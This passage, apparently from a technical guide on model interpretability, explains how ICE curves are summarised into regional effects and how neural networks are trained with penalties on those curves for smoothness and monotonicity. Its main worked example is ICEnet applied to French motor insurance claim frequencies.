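where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are uniform between −1 and 1 and $X_3$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Three more inputs have no effect. The true slope in $X_2$ is 16, 8, 0 or −8, depending on $X_1$ and $X_3$, and each slope applies to about a quarter of the records. Since the curves are straight lines, $R$ is proportional to the variance of their slopes within a group, and we can work out what each split achieves:

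| Split | Average slope in each region | Variance of slopes left within regions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 80 |
| On $X_1$ at 0 | 8 and 0 | 64 |
| On $X_3$ | 12 and −4 | 16 |
| On $X_3$, then on $X_1$ at 0 | 16, 8, 0 and −8 | 0 |

The best first split is on $X_3$, which removes 80 percent of the variance, and splitting both resulting regions on $X_1$ removes the rest. The order of the splits ranks the two interactions by strength, which neither the ICE plot nor feature impact can do. These figures are for the true formula. With a fitted model, some variance would remain in every region.

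Herbinger and colleagues fitted a random forest of 500 trees to these records and applied VINE to its curves. The user has to choose VINE's number of clusters in advance. With two clusters, VINE correctly separated the curves by $X_3$. With five, it merged the clusters into three, some of which still mixed curves with clearly different slopes.

REPID uses a separate tree to find regions for each plotted input, so a model with 20 inputs can need 20 trees. Herbinger and co-authors later generalised the method to look for regions that reduce the interactions of several inputs at once, and this version also works with ALE curves.

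### Impossible copies in the summaries

Feature impact, clusters and regional PDPs computed from ICE curves have the same extrapolation problem as the curves. A summary can make the problem harder to notice because it leaves out the dots that mark each individual's real value.

Yeh and Ngo offer a partial remedy. They give less weight to copies that are far from the real record by multiplying each slope by

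$$\lambda^{|z_k - x_{Si}|/\sigma_S}, \qquad 0 < \lambda \le 1,$$

where $x_{Si}$ is the individual's real value, and dividing by the sum of the weights. With $\lambda = 0.75$, a copy two standard deviations away counts 0.56 times as much as the real record. In the cancer data, this version had a correlation of 0.99 with the unweighted one, so it changed little. It also measures only how far the plotted input has moved. If two inputs are almost identical, a small change in one can already be impossible, whereas a large change in an unrelated input may be harmless.

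Clustering can produce findings that depend on impossible combinations of feature values. In an early version of the bicycle analysis, one group consisted of spring records whose curves for the month were unusually low from July to December, but the data contain no spring records in December. Britton uses this result to recommend that the analyst drop the month or the season, but an automatic description doesn't show that part of a curve is impossible. The same problem applies to the apartments, whose floor areas run from 9 to 2,000 square metres, so a curve over the full range would include a studio of 2,000 square metres.

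REPID adds up disagreement over the whole grid, so it may choose a split because the model extrapolates differently for two groups. ALE curves reduce this risk, and grouping the curves differently can too. *RHALE* (2023), a paper on ALE, cites several methods that cluster ICE curves to deal with correlated inputs.

### A hidden effect without its structure

The objection in *Beyond Additive Decompositions* that ICE curves do not show a model's structure rests on the example

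$$Y = X_1^2\,X_2\,(1 + X_3) + \varepsilon,$$

with independent, normally distributed inputs. $X_1$ has mean 0, and the other two have mean −1. Since $1 + X_3$ averages zero, the PDP for $X_1$ is flat. Individual $i$'s ICE curve is the parabola $c_iX_1^2$ with $c_i = x_{2i}(1 + x_{3i})$. A plot of many such curves shows that $X_1$ matters, but it doesn't show that $c_i$ is a product of two other inputs. The paper adds that reducing the curves to one summary requires the analyst to choose and justify a statistic.

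Feature impact would detect $X_1$ here because it ignores signs. REPID would have more difficulty. With the paper's standard deviations of 1.5 for $X_2$ and 0.8 for $X_3$, the best first split on $X_3$ removes only about a fifth of the variance of $c_i$. A first split on $X_2$ removes none of it, because $c_i$ averages zero on both sides. If $X_2$ also had mean zero, no single split would reduce the variance, even though splitting on both inputs would. An algorithm that looks only one split ahead could then stop immediately or choose its first split by chance.

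Instead of a better summary, the paper proposes a different model, Tensor Separation Learning. It predicts with a sum of a few terms, each of the form

$$\lambda_+\prod_{j} m_{+,j}(x_j) \;-\; \lambda_-\prod_{j} m_{-,j}(x_j),$$

where every $m$ is a positive function of one input. Because the functions are positive, the PDP of a single product can't average out to zero and always keeps the shape of the plotted input's function. Effects can still cancel between the two products, so the paper plots them separately. For each input it also plots the geometric mean of the two functions, called the backbone, which shows how strongly the input scales the term. In the example, the backbone for $X_1$ recovers the parabola that the PDP misses.

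This method helps only someone free to replace the model, since it doesn't explain a forest already in use. The loss of accuracy is often modest. On California house prices, its root-mean-square error was about $49,400, compared with $45,000 for boosted trees. Across 27 benchmark datasets, it was among the three most accurate interpretable models on 17 and the best on five. Additive models with a few pairwise interactions remain stronger when the data are largely additive, according to the paper.

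The algorithm also doesn't always find the true structure. In the California model, the first term has peaks at the longitudes of Los Angeles and San Francisco and at the latitude of the Bay Area. Multiplying these peaks gives high prices in inland desert that shares a longitude with one city and a latitude with the other, and the second term has to subtract the error. Different products can also fit the same data equally well, especially when some combinations of inputs never occur, so two runs of the algorithm may produce nearly the same predictions from different functions.

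## How can a curve become part of a model's training?

An analyst who finds an implausible ICE curve, such as one in which predicted bicycle rentals fall as the weather gets warmer, can discard the model or try another algorithm. With a neural network, the analyst can also change the training so that an implausible curve raises the quantity that training minimises, just as a wrong prediction does.

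### Predictions without outcomes

A neural network computes its predictions from the inputs and many adjustable numbers called weights, written together as $\theta$. Training usually starts from random weights and repeats one step many times. The software takes a small random set of records (a minibatch), measures the error of the predictions, calculates how the error changes with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. This procedure, gradient descent, can minimise any quantity whose derivative with respect to the weights we can compute.

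An ICE curve consists of such quantities. Its height at grid value $z_k$ is $f_\theta(z_k, x_{Ci})$, the network's output for a copy of record $i$ with one input replaced. These copies are the pseudo-data. Nobody knows what outcome a copy would have had, so it can't contribute to the prediction error. But the requirement that a curve must rise concerns only the predictions, and checking it takes no outcomes. The general loss is therefore

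$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(y_i, f_\theta(\mathbf{x}_i)\big) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P\big(f_\theta(z_1, x_{Ci}), \dots, f_\theta(z_K, x_{Ci})\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary prediction error on real records. In the second term, the penalty $P$ is zero when a curve meets the requirement and grows with the size of the violation, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. For example, *DIM* (2025) adds $\lambda$ times a monotonicity penalty to the mean squared error.

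For a curve that should rise, we could use the sum of squared falls,

$$P = \sum_{k=2}^{K} \max\big(0,\; f_i(z_{k-1}) - f_i(z_k)\big)^2.$$

If the prediction falls from 10 to 8 between two grid values and rises everywhere else, $P$ is 4. To see what a training step does about it, we apply the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial P}{\partial f_i(z_k)} \cdot \frac{\partial f_\theta(z_k, x_{Ci})}{\partial \theta}.$$

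The first factor is +4 for the point at 10 and −4 for the point at 8, so gradient descent lowers the first prediction and raises the second. The second factor measures how each prediction responds to the weights, and the software computes it the same way for a copy as for a real record. Since the same weights produce all the predictions, correcting the curve also changes predictions for real people. *Smoothness and monotonicity constraints for neural networks using ICEnet* (Richman and Wüthrich, 2024) presents ICEnet, a method designed for insurance pricing that applies one network to real records and pseudo-data in this way.

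Decision trees don't allow this because they have no weights to improve through small adjustments. Software for boosted trees can also enforce monotonicity, but by changing how the trees grow.

The extra computation can be large. With $B$ records in a minibatch, $J$ constrained inputs and $K$ grid values, each training step needs $B(1 + JK)$ predictions instead of $B$. For 32 records, two inputs and 20 grid values, each step needs 1,312 predictions instead of 32. The pseudo-data are not needed after training, so a new prediction then takes the same computation as with an ordinary network.

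### How much weight the penalty needs

A model with a single weight shows what $\lambda$ does. Take $f(x) = wx$, and suppose that the prediction error is $(w+1)^2$, so the data favour $w = -1$. An expert requires the curve not to fall, which means $w \ge 0$. With a squared penalty, the loss for negative $w$ is

$$(w+1)^2 + \lambda w^2,$$

and its minimum is at $w = -1/(1+\lambda)$. This gives −0.5 for $\lambda = 1$, −0.1 for $\lambda = 9$ and −0.01 for $\lambda = 99$. The slope gets as close to zero as we like but always stays negative. If the penalty is $\lambda|w|$ instead, the minimum is at $w = \lambda/2 - 1$ until $\lambda$ reaches 2, and from then on it is exactly 0.

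Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, describe the same contrast in general. A linear penalty can satisfy a constraint exactly at some finite weight, whereas a squared one generally does so only as the weight goes to infinity. They add that people who train neural networks mostly ignore such considerations. In the example, meeting the requirement raises the prediction error from 0 to 1. That increase is worth accepting if the training data were misleading but not if the expert was wrong, and the loss is the same in both cases.

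### Pairs of artificial applicants

The idea is older than ICE plots. Sill and Abu-Mostafa (1996), in *Monotonicity Hints*, trained small networks to predict which of 666 credit card applicants would default. They generated pairs of artificial applicants who differed in one input. If the difference between the two predictions had the wrong sign, they added its square to the penalty. Each pair is in effect an ICE curve with a grid of two values. They used 500 pairs for each of the six inputs and gave the penalty a weight of 5,000, a high value they picked "somewhat arbitrarily".

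Over 200 random divisions of the data, the network's average error on test applicants was 24.6 percent without the penalty and 21.8 percent with it. Stopping the training early, a standard way to reduce overfitting, gave an error of 23.4 percent, and a linear model gave 23.7 percent. In a second task, predicting from five blood tests how much 345 patients drank, the penalty reduced the mean squared error from 0.920 to 0.830. Always predicting the mean gives an error of 1.

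The meanings of the credit inputs were confidential, so nobody could say which of them should raise the risk of default. Sill and Abu-Mostafa took the directions from a linear model fitted to the same training data. The only outside knowledge was the assumption that each input either always raises or always lowers the risk, and even this helped. They attribute the improvement to the penalty reducing the network's freedom to fit noise. During ordinary training on the credit data, violations of monotonicity increased along with overfitting.

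### Wrong shapes and target curves

The penalties so far only rule out wrong shapes, so a curve that rises slowly satisfies them as well as one that rises steeply. If an expert can draw the whole curve, training can instead penalise the distance from this target curve $t$:

$$P = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f_i(z_k) - t(z_k)\big)^2.$$

Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, use a loss of this type to pull a network's PDP toward a known formula. Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*, use an intermediate constraint that matches the slope of the network's learned effect to the slope of the expert's curve without constraining the effect's height.

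The three penalties can rank the same curves very differently. Here the target is 0, 1, 2 at three grid values one unit apart:

| Predictions at the three grid values | Sum of squared falls | Squared differences in slope | Squared differences in height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 11, 12 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| 0, 5, 6 | 0 | 16 | 32 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

Only the last curve falls at any point, yet it is much closer to the target than 0, 5, 6, which has an acceptable shape. It is also odd to require an individual's curve to match the target's height, because the curve 10, 11, 12 may belong to someone whose prediction is higher for other reasons.

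Matching also requires more knowledge than most experts have. Kancheti and colleagues observe that experts often know the shape of an effect, such as the J-shaped relationship between alcohol and heart disease, but not the function that describes it. If a user supplies only a shape, the researchers' method estimates the most likely function of that shape from the data, so part of the "expert's" curve comes from records the network already trains on.

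Wiedemann and colleagues also point out that a penalty on wrong shapes has a gradient of zero once a curve is acceptable. Later training steps can then push the curve back into violation as they reduce the prediction error, and the penalty reacts only afterwards. The squared distance from a target, by contrast, has a zero gradient only at the target, so it keeps pulling the curve toward it. This is an advantage if the target is right, but a wrong target keeps pulling the curve away from the data. A penalty on falling curves avoids this by letting the data determine which rising curve the model learns.

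For either type, the expert has to know which causal effect the requirement describes. An ICE curve keeps mediators fixed, so a constraint on it applies to the direct effect. In the earlier blood pressure example, an hour of weekly exercise lowered blood pressure by 2 points in total, half of it through weight. Suppose someone takes the −2 from a trial and trains a model that includes weight until its ICE curves have that slope. Its predictions then include the effect through weight twice. If we add an hour of exercise to a record and lower the weight as that exercise would, the prediction falls by 3 points instead of 2. Kancheti and colleagues use different penalties for direct and total effects for this reason.

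### Every individual or only the average

A requirement can apply to each ICE curve or only to their average, the PDP. For example, if two people's curves are straight lines with slopes of +3 and −1, the PDP has a slope of +1. A penalty on falling PDPs is then zero, so it does nothing to correct the second person's falling curve. Penalising each person's squared negative slope instead gives penalties of 0 and 1, which average 0.5.

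In the other direction, curves that all rise have a rising average. The general version of this follows from Jensen's inequality. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. At the midpoint of two values $a$ and $b$, this means

$$P\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right) \le \frac{P(a) + P(b)}{2}.$$

For the square, we can check it by multiplying out, since the right side exceeds the left by $\left(\frac{a-b}{2}\right)^2$, which is never negative. Jensen's inequality extends the statement to any number of values, and it also holds for whole lists of predictions:

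$$P\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\right) \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(f_i).$$

The left side is the penalty on the PDP, and the right side is the average penalty on the ICE curves. The sum of squared falls and the two matching penalties in the table are convex because each squares differences that are linear in the predictions, or the positive parts of those differences. Reducing such a penalty to zero on every ICE curve therefore also reduces it to zero on the PDP. Richman and Wüthrich rely on this when they remark that constraining every ICE curve also constrains the PDP. In an additive model the ICE curves are parallel, so a penalty on slopes or falls is the same whether it is applied to the ICE curves or to the PDP.

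The stronger constraint can be too strong. When the aim is to match a target slope $t$, the average individual penalty splits into two parts,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - t)^2 = (\bar s - t)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - \bar s)^2,$$

where $s_i$ is the slope of curve $i$ and $\bar s$ the average slope. With slopes of +3 and −1 and a target of +1, the first part is 0 and the second is 4. The PDP already matches perfectly, and the whole penalty falls on the difference between the two people. Giving everyone the same target slope at every grid value therefore pushes the model toward additivity. Giving everyone the same target heights goes further still, because a model that matches them perfectly ignores all the other inputs.

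The right constraint depends on what the expert knows. A higher insured sum should never lower the expected cost of a claim for any policy, so this constraint belongs on the ICE curves. The depression trial, by contrast, found hardly any difference between the two treatments on average. A flat PDP fits that finding and still allows the patients' curves to cross, but forcing every patient's curve to be flat would erase the interaction that made the data interesting. Claes and colleagues constrain only the PDP and name ICE constraints as future work for effects "that the PD would cancel".

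Richman and Wüthrich mention that one could penalise the PDP computed from each minibatch. When minibatches are small, this is stricter than penalising the PDP of the whole population. With one record per minibatch, the PDP is identical to that record's ICE curve, so the constraint applies to individuals. Suppose half of a large population has a slope of +3 and half a slope of −1, and each minibatch contains two random people. A quarter of the minibatches will contain two people with falling curves, and only these minibatches will have a falling PDP. The expected penalty is then 0.25, compared with 0 for the population's PDP and 0.5 for individual ICE curves.

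### Fitting a line to each curve

An early method that puts ICE curves themselves into the loss is Wakasugi's *Sensitivity Direction Learning with Neural Networks Using Domain Knowledge as Soft Shape Constraints* (2021). Wakasugi, an engineer at Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, wanted networks to respect what engineers know about their equipment even when the data come from a narrow range of operating conditions. The user writes a table that gives each input a direction (increase, decrease, convex, concave or negligible) and numerical limits. Each training step then works as follows:

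1. Take a minibatch and compute the ordinary prediction error $e_p$.
2. For each input in the table, choose $m$ grid values and compute the ICE curve of every record in the minibatch.
3. Fit a straight line to each curve and note its slope $a_i$.
4. Compare the slope with the limits and square any violation.
5. Average the squared violations over the $n$ records, add up the results for all inputs to get $e_{sd}$, and update the weights to reduce $e_p + r\,e_{sd}$.

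The "mixing ratio" $r$ has the role of $\lambda$. If the grid values average zero, the fitted slope is

$$a_i = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k\left(f_i(z_k) - \bar f_i\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k^2},$$

where $\bar f_i$ is the average height of the curve, and the penalty for one input is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\max(0,\, a_i - a_{\max})^2 + \max(0,\, a_{\min} - a_i)^2\right].$$

A lower limit on the slope is enough for an input that should raise the prediction, and an upper limit is enough for one that should lower it. An input that should have almost no effect needs both limits, one just below zero and one just above. For example, if the lower limit is 0.5 and three curves have slopes of 0.8, 0.2 and −0.5, the violations are 0, 0.3 and 1. The penalty is the mean of their squares, $(0 + 0.09 + 1)/3 \approx 0.36$.

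A line is a forgiving summary. Small wiggles in a curve don't change its slope much, which is convenient when the knowledge is approximate. But larger departures can escape as well. Take a curve with values 0, −1 and 2 at $x = -1$, 0 and 1. Its fitted slope is

$$\frac{(-1)\cdot 0 + 0\cdot(-1) + 1\cdot 2}{1 + 0 + 1} = 1,$$

so it satisfies a lower limit of 0.5 with no penalty at all, although it falls over the whole left half. (The average height drops out because the grid values sum to zero.) The sum of squared falls would be 1. In the same way, the parabola $x^2$ has a fitted slope of zero on this grid and passes as negligible.

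For effects that change direction, the method looks at slopes along the curve. Electricity demand, for instance, falls as cold weather turns mild and rises again when people switch on air conditioning. Wakasugi fits a line to the derivative of each ICE curve,

$$f_i'(x) \approx b_i + c_i x.$$

Here $c_i$ measures the curvature, and the curve turns where the line crosses zero, at $x = -b_i/c_i$. For the curve $(x - 0.2)^2$, the derivative is $-0.4 + 2x$, so the curvature is 2 and the turning point is 0.2. The convex version sets a lower limit on the curvature and lower and upper limits on the turning point. The concave version requires a hill instead of a valley, so it sets a negative upper limit on the curvature. This meaning of "convex" is narrower than the mathematical one, which includes curves that rise throughout, such as $e^x$.

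Dividing by the curvature can put the turning point of a nearly straight curve far outside any sensible grid. For example, a curve with derivative $0.5 + 0.01x$ has its calculated turning point at −50. If the limits are −0.58 and 0.58, the squared violation is about 2,442. The turning-point penalty is also not convex, so Jensen's inequality doesn't apply to it. Two curves with derivatives $x$ and $0.099 - 0.99x$ turn at 0 and 0.1, but their average turns at −9.9. The PDP can therefore turn far outside the limits even when both individual curves turn within them.

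### Rules that contradict the data

Wakasugi's first experiment tested whether the penalty can shape the curves. The data had 200 records whose outcome rose evenly from 0 to 1. Each of the five inputs was the outcome plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so every input rose with the outcome. Wakasugi chose rules that conflicted with this pattern. In one of the ten sets of rules, the first input had to be convex, the second concave, the third increasing, the fourth decreasing and the fifth negligible, with limits drawn at random.

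On 50 test records, the median violation over the ten sets was 8,540 for a network trained without the penalty. With the penalty, it fell to 2.03 at a mixing ratio of 0.01, 0.64 at 0.1 and 0.24 at 1, then rose slightly to 0.27 at 10. The plotted curves for one set had the five required shapes.

Division by curvature probably accounts for much of the figure of 8,540. An ordinary network fitted to these data should have almost straight curves, whose calculated turning points can be anywhere. The standard deviation across the ten sets was about four million. The decline from 2.03 to 0.24 better indicates the effect of strengthening the penalty.

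A network can predict well even when its curves fall for an input that really rises with the outcome. Here $x_3$ and $x_4$ are nearly equal in every real record, so the formula $2x_3 - x_4$ gives the outcome plus noise, even though its ICE curves for $x_4$ fall. These curves differ from those of a sensible model mainly at combinations that hardly occur, such as a high $x_4$ with a low $x_3$. Correlated inputs allow any flexible model to have differently shaped curves with similar accuracy, and the penalty makes use of this freedom.

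However, this freedom can make predictions less accurate. The noise in $2x_3 - x_4$ has a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.045 for the average of all five inputs. Wakasugi observed that the prediction error and the violations both levelled off after about 50 passes through the data and concluded that they did not conflict. But the paper does not report the unpenalised network's prediction error, which is needed to measure the loss of accuracy. The experiment does show that the penalty can impose false rules, so a well-shaped ICE curve from a constrained model is no evidence that the rule behind it is true.

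### Training on a misleading slice

The second experiment combined true rules with misleading training data. One dataset has 731 days of bicycle rentals, which generally increase with the perceived temperature. Wakasugi found the direction in which rentals and temperature vary most, divided the training records into five or nine equal groups along it, and kept only the middle group. This left roughly 117 or 65 days in a thin band across the overall trend, where rentals fall as the temperature rises. The test days still covered the full range. Wakasugi took similar slices of data on a power plant, whose output falls in hot weather, and on forecasts of the next day's maximum temperature.

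The rules covered two inputs per dataset. For bicycles, rentals had to increase with both the actual and the perceived temperature. The competitors included two constrained models, an ensemble of lattices (a type of network that can guarantee monotonicity) and linear regression with limits on its coefficients. The table gives the median root-mean-square error over five divisions of the data:

| | Bicycles, middle fifth | Bicycles, middle ninth | Power plant | Temperature forecast |
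|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.934 | 1.284 | 0.991 | 1.767 |
| Random forest | 0.969 | 1.341 | 1.149 | 1.483 |
| Neural network | 0.908 | 1.282 | 1.369 | 1.481 |
| Lattice ensemble | 0.591 | 0.621 | 0.862 | 1.019 |
| Constrained linear regression | 0.529 | 0.547 | 0.328 | 0.794 |
| Sensitivity Direction Learning | 0.510 | 0.515 | 0.414 | 0.759 |

For the middle fifth of the bicycle data, the penalty reduced the network's error from 0.908 to 0.510. The unconstrained models had learned that warm weather discourages cyclists, so their ICE curves fell as temperature rose.

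Most of the improvement, though, comes from the rule rather than the ICE curves. Constrained linear regression, which doesn't need the curves because each coefficient is already a slope, achieved about 95 percent of the same reduction. Its error of 0.529 differs from 0.510 by much less than the results varied between divisions of the data. On the power plant data its error was clearly lower, at 0.328 against 0.414. Wakasugi suggests that a network is worth using only where the task needs its flexibility. The results without constraints fit this, since plain linear regression also beat the plain network on the power plant data.

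The penalty added about 12 times the ordinary training time on average. For the power plant, training took 142 seconds instead of 11, while constrained linear regression took 0.004 seconds. Wakasugi reasonably argues that biased datasets tend to be small, and suggests computing the penalty only once every few steps if speed matters.

The way the limits were chosen is a more serious problem. Wakasugi tried 15 values for each dataset and reported the one with the lowest median error on the test records, which makes the scores too favourable. The competing constrained models had the same advantage, with 15 or 16 settings each, but the unconstrained ones did not. The test records also covered the full range of conditions, so using their errors to choose a limit of 0.5 over 0.3 brought in information about the true slope that someone with only the misleading slice would not have. With a limit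 of 0.3, the method did about as well as the lattice ensemble. For users who don't know the right value, Wakasugi recommends a small limit such as 0.2, because too large a limit can make the predictions worse.

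## How does ICEnet keep insurance predictions smooth and monotone?

The shape of a pricing model's curves affects car insurance customers because their inputs change every year, as the driver and car get older and the claims record gets better or worse. If the predicted number of claims goes up at age 41 and down again at 42, the premium may do the same. Richman and Wüthrich point out that such changes are hard to explain to customers and that answering their queries costs money. A jagged curve can also mean that the data at some ages are too sparse to rely on.

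Insurers also expect the prediction to move in only one direction as certain inputs rise. French motor insurers, for example, give each driver a bonus-malus score, which rises after accidents and falls after years without any. If the ICE curve for this score fell anywhere, some drivers would pay less for having a worse record. Burning Cost (2026), a blog about insurance pricing, adds that a premium which falls as the risk rises is hard to defend under Britain's Consumer Duty rules, which since July 2023 have required insurers to show that their prices are fair value.

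Insurers usually set prices with a generalised linear model, in which actuaries can fit the coefficients for an input such as age and then smooth them by hand. A neural network has no separate coefficients for age, and changing one of its weights can alter the predictions for everyone. Richman and Wüthrich's ICEnet (preprint 2023, published in the *Annals of Actuarial Science* in 2024) smooths the predictions during training instead.

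### The two penalties

ICEnet runs one network on the real records and their pseudo-data, and adds up to two penalties to the loss for each ICE curve.

The smoothness penalty for a curve with $K$ grid values is

$$P_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k=4}^{K}\left[\Delta^3 f_i(z_k)\right]^2,$$

where $\Delta^3$ is the third difference. To calculate it, we subtract each prediction from the next to get the first differences, subtract neighbouring first differences to get the second differences, and do this once more. Written out, it is

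$$\Delta^3 f_i(z_k) = f_i(z_k) - 3f_i(z_{k-1}) + 3f_i(z_{k-2}) - f_i(z_{k-3}).$$

The monotonicity penalty for a curve that should rise adds up the sizes of its falls:

$$P_{\text{mono}} = \sum_{k=2}^{K}\max\big(0,\; f_i(z_{k-1}) - f_i(z_k)\big).$$

For a curve that should fall, the two predictions swap places. Each penalty has its own weight for each input, so an analyst can smooth the curve for driver age strongly and the curve for vehicle age only a little.

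As an example, take a driver whose predicted number of claims per year should rise over five grid values:

| | 1st value | 2nd value | 3rd value | 4th value | 5th value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| First difference | | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| Second difference | | | +0.02 | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| Third difference | | | | −0.06 | +0.07 |

Before weighting, the curve's monotonicity penalty is 0.01, because it falls once, by 0.01, and its smoothness penalty is $0.06^2 + 0.07^2 = 0.0085$. If training raised the fourth prediction from 0.08 to 0.09, the curve would no longer fall and the monotonicity penalty would be zero. The smoothness penalty would still be 0.0041, because the curve would rise steeply, flatten out and then rise again.

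The smoothness penalty comes from a method that Whittaker and Henderson developed in the 1920s, which American actuaries have often used to smooth tables of death rates by age. It uses third differences, which are zero for any straight line or parabola on an evenly spaced grid. For instance, 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 has first differences of 3, 5, 7 and 9, second differences of 2, and third differences of 0. The penalty can therefore remove a bump at age 41 without discouraging a broad valley in which middle-aged drivers have fewer claims than young and old drivers.

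If we multiply every prediction in the table by ten, the monotonicity penalty grows tenfold, but the smoothness penalty grows a hundredfold, to 0.85. The same smoothness weight therefore affects high-risk drivers' curves much more than low-risk drivers'. The smoothness penalty also treats all neighbouring grid values as equally far apart. The grid for population density consists of percentiles, so a curve that is smooth by this measure can still be steep when we plot it against people per square kilometre.

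The published formula adds up the falls, but Richman and Wüthrich's code squares each fall first. The difference matters most for gradual declines. A fall of 0.01 spread evenly over 100 steps has a penalty of 0.01 under the formula, but only $100 \times 0.0001^2 = 0.000001$ under the code. If the experiments used the squared version, the monotonicity penalty was much weaker than its weights suggest.

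### French motor insurance

Richman and Wüthrich tested ICEnet on French motor liability insurance, which pays for harm that drivers cause to others. The training set has 610,206 records with 23,737 claims, and the test set has 67,801 records with 2,644 claims. Both sets have about 7.4 claims per 100 years of cover. The network has three hidden layers, with 32, 16 and 8 units, and predicts how many claims per year to expect from a driver.

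Four of the nine inputs, such as the region and the make of the car, have no natural order, so smoothness and monotonicity do not apply to them. ICEnet constrains the other five:

| Input | Grid values | Weight on smoothness | Weight on monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver age | 83 | 10 | 0 |
| Vehicle age | 77 | 1 | 0 |
| Bonus-malus score | 111 | 1 | 100 |
| Population density | 100 | 1 | 100 |
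| Vehicle power | 12 | 1 | 100 |

The predictions must rise with the last three inputs. Richman and Wüthrich chose the weights by hand, trying different values until the ICE curves looked acceptable, without considering the effect on accuracy. Their accuracy results are therefore easier to trust than Wakasugi's, because Wakasugi chose limits using the test records. However, another actuary could reasonably have chosen different weights and obtained different curves.

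The grids have 383 values in total, so each pass through the data requires 384 predictions per record instead of one. Over the whole training set, that adds about 234 million pseudo-records. Training took about 12 minutes on a graphics processor (GPU), while the plain network took about 3 minutes on an ordinary processor. Because the hardware differed, the fourfold difference in time understates the extra computation. The method is still practical, since a GPU makes many predictions at the same time. In a smaller simulated example, doubling the grid from 100 to 200 values per input increased the training time from 6 minutes to 9.

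### Accuracy with and without the constraints

The prediction error in this experiment is the Poisson deviance, a standard measure for counts. For a record with $y$ claims and a prediction of $\hat y$, it is

$$2\left[\hat y - y + y\log\frac{y}{\hat y}\right],$$

where the last term is zero if there were no claims. With a prediction of 0.07, the deviance is 0.14 if the driver has no claims and about 3.46 if the driver has one. Most of the loss reflects the fact that nobody can know which drivers will have accidents, so even clearly different models can have similar averages.

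Because training is partly random, Richman and Wüthrich trained each version ten times. They also averaged the ten networks' predictions for each record and calculated the loss of that average. The results on the test records were:

| | Mean loss over ten runs | Standard deviation between runs | Loss of the averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.2387 | 0.00035 | 0.2383 |
| Both constraints | 0.2388 | 0.00024 | 0.2385 |
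| Smoothness only | 0.2388 | 0.00039 | 0.2385 |
| Monotonicity only | 0.2385 | 0.00014 | 0.2382 |

Adding both constraints raised the mean loss by 0.0001, which is less than a third of the plain network's standard deviation between runs. With ten runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is also about 0.0001, so the experiment showed no clear loss of accuracy. This is the most useful result for an insurer that needs smooth and monotone predictions.

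Richman and Wüthrich also conclude that the monotonicity constraints improve performance on new data. Using monotonicity alone lowered the mean loss by 0.0002, which is less than two standard errors, and lowered the loss of the averaged predictions by only 0.0001. An improvement is plausible, since Sill and Abu-Mostafa's monotonicity penalty clearly reduced test errors on much smaller datasets, but with more than 600,000 records there is less overfitting to prevent. The runs also share one split into training and test records, so their spread doesn't include the uncertainty from having only 2,644 test claims.

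They also argue that the constraints reduce overfitting because the gap between training and test loss shrank. For the plain network, the mean losses were 0.2381 in training and 0.2387 in testing, a gap of 0.0006. With both constraints, they were 0.2386 and 0.2388, a gap of 0.0002. But the gap shrank because the constrained network fits the training data less closely, as we would expect. This neither helped nor clearly hurt its predictions for new drivers.

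### What happened to the curves

The constraints changed the curves much more than they changed the accuracy. The plain networks' PDPs for bonus-malus, density and vehicle age were rough, and parts of some curves fell where they should have risen. For driver age and vehicle power, the PDPs also had different shapes in different runs. An insurer that retrained the plain network on the same data could therefore have charged young drivers a different price purely by chance. The constrained networks' PDPs were smoother and varied less in shape between runs.

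Some individual curves changed direction under the constraints. For one test record, the plain network's prediction fell as population density increased, and for another it fell as the car became more powerful. In both cases the constrained network's prediction rose. For a third record, the plain network predicted more than one claim per year at some vehicle ages, and the constrained network's predictions were much lower. Richman and Wüthrich welcome this side effect, since insurers would be unlikely to accept a customer expected to claim that often. It probably occurs because the smoothness penalty grows with the square of the predictions.

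Richman and Wüthrich chose these examples from among the plain network's least monotone and least smooth curves, so typical changes were smaller. To examine all the test records, they calculated each curve's penalties under both networks and plotted the differences. Most differences were close to zero, but a small share of curves became much smoother or more monotone. A few bonus-malus and density curves became less monotone. They say this happened where the plain network's curve was already monotone and the constrained network altered it.

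The PDP for the bonus-malus score changed the most. In the plain network it rose almost vertically at the highest scores, but in the constrained network it was much flatter. Few drivers have such high scores, so the steep rise may have been mostly noise, but it could also have been a real increase in risk that the smoothness penalty removed. The overall test loss is weak evidence either way because it includes so few of these drivers. An insurer would want to check their claims separately before using the flatter curve, which would lower their premiums.

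### From smooth curves to smooth premiums

Smooth, monotone ICE curves for claim frequency do not guarantee smooth, monotone premiums, because the expected cost of a policy is the predicted claim frequency multiplied by the predicted cost per claim. Suppose a more powerful car has a higher predicted frequency, 0.06 claims per year instead of 0.05, but a lower predicted cost per claim, 1,500 euros instead of 2,000. The expected cost then falls from 100 to 90 euros. Richman and Wüthrich tested ICEnet only on frequency and left claim costs to future work. To make the premium monotone, an insurer could apply the penalty to both models or to the product of their predictions.

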